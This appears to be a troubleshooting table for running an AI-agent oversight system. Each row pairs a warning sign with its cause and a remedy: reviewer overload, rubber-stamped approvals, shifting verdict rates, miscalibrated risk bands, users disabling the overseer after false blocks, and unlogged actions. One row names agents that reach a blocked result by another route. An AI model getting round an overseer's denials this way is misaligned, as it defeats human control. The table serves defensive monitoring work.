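| Unanswered questions keep getting older | There are more questions than reviewers can handle | Slow the agents, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers |
| Approvals per hour rise while time per question falls | Reviewers have stopped reading | Send fewer questions and plant more test cases |
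| The share of "ask" or "block" verdicts changes suddenly | A new model, a new kind of work or an attacker filling the queue | Rerun the labelled test cases |
| More than 0.1% of the audited actions in the lowest band are harmful | The overseer underestimates the risk | Find the missing information and recalibrate |
| Agents get a blocked result by another route | Denials delay harm without preventing it | End the run and close the route |
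| Users override denials, write broad "allow" rules or switch the overseer off | Too many false blocks | Examine the commands it blocks most often |
| An action runs without a recorded verdict | Something bypasses the overseer or fails open | Stop the agent until someone finds the gap |
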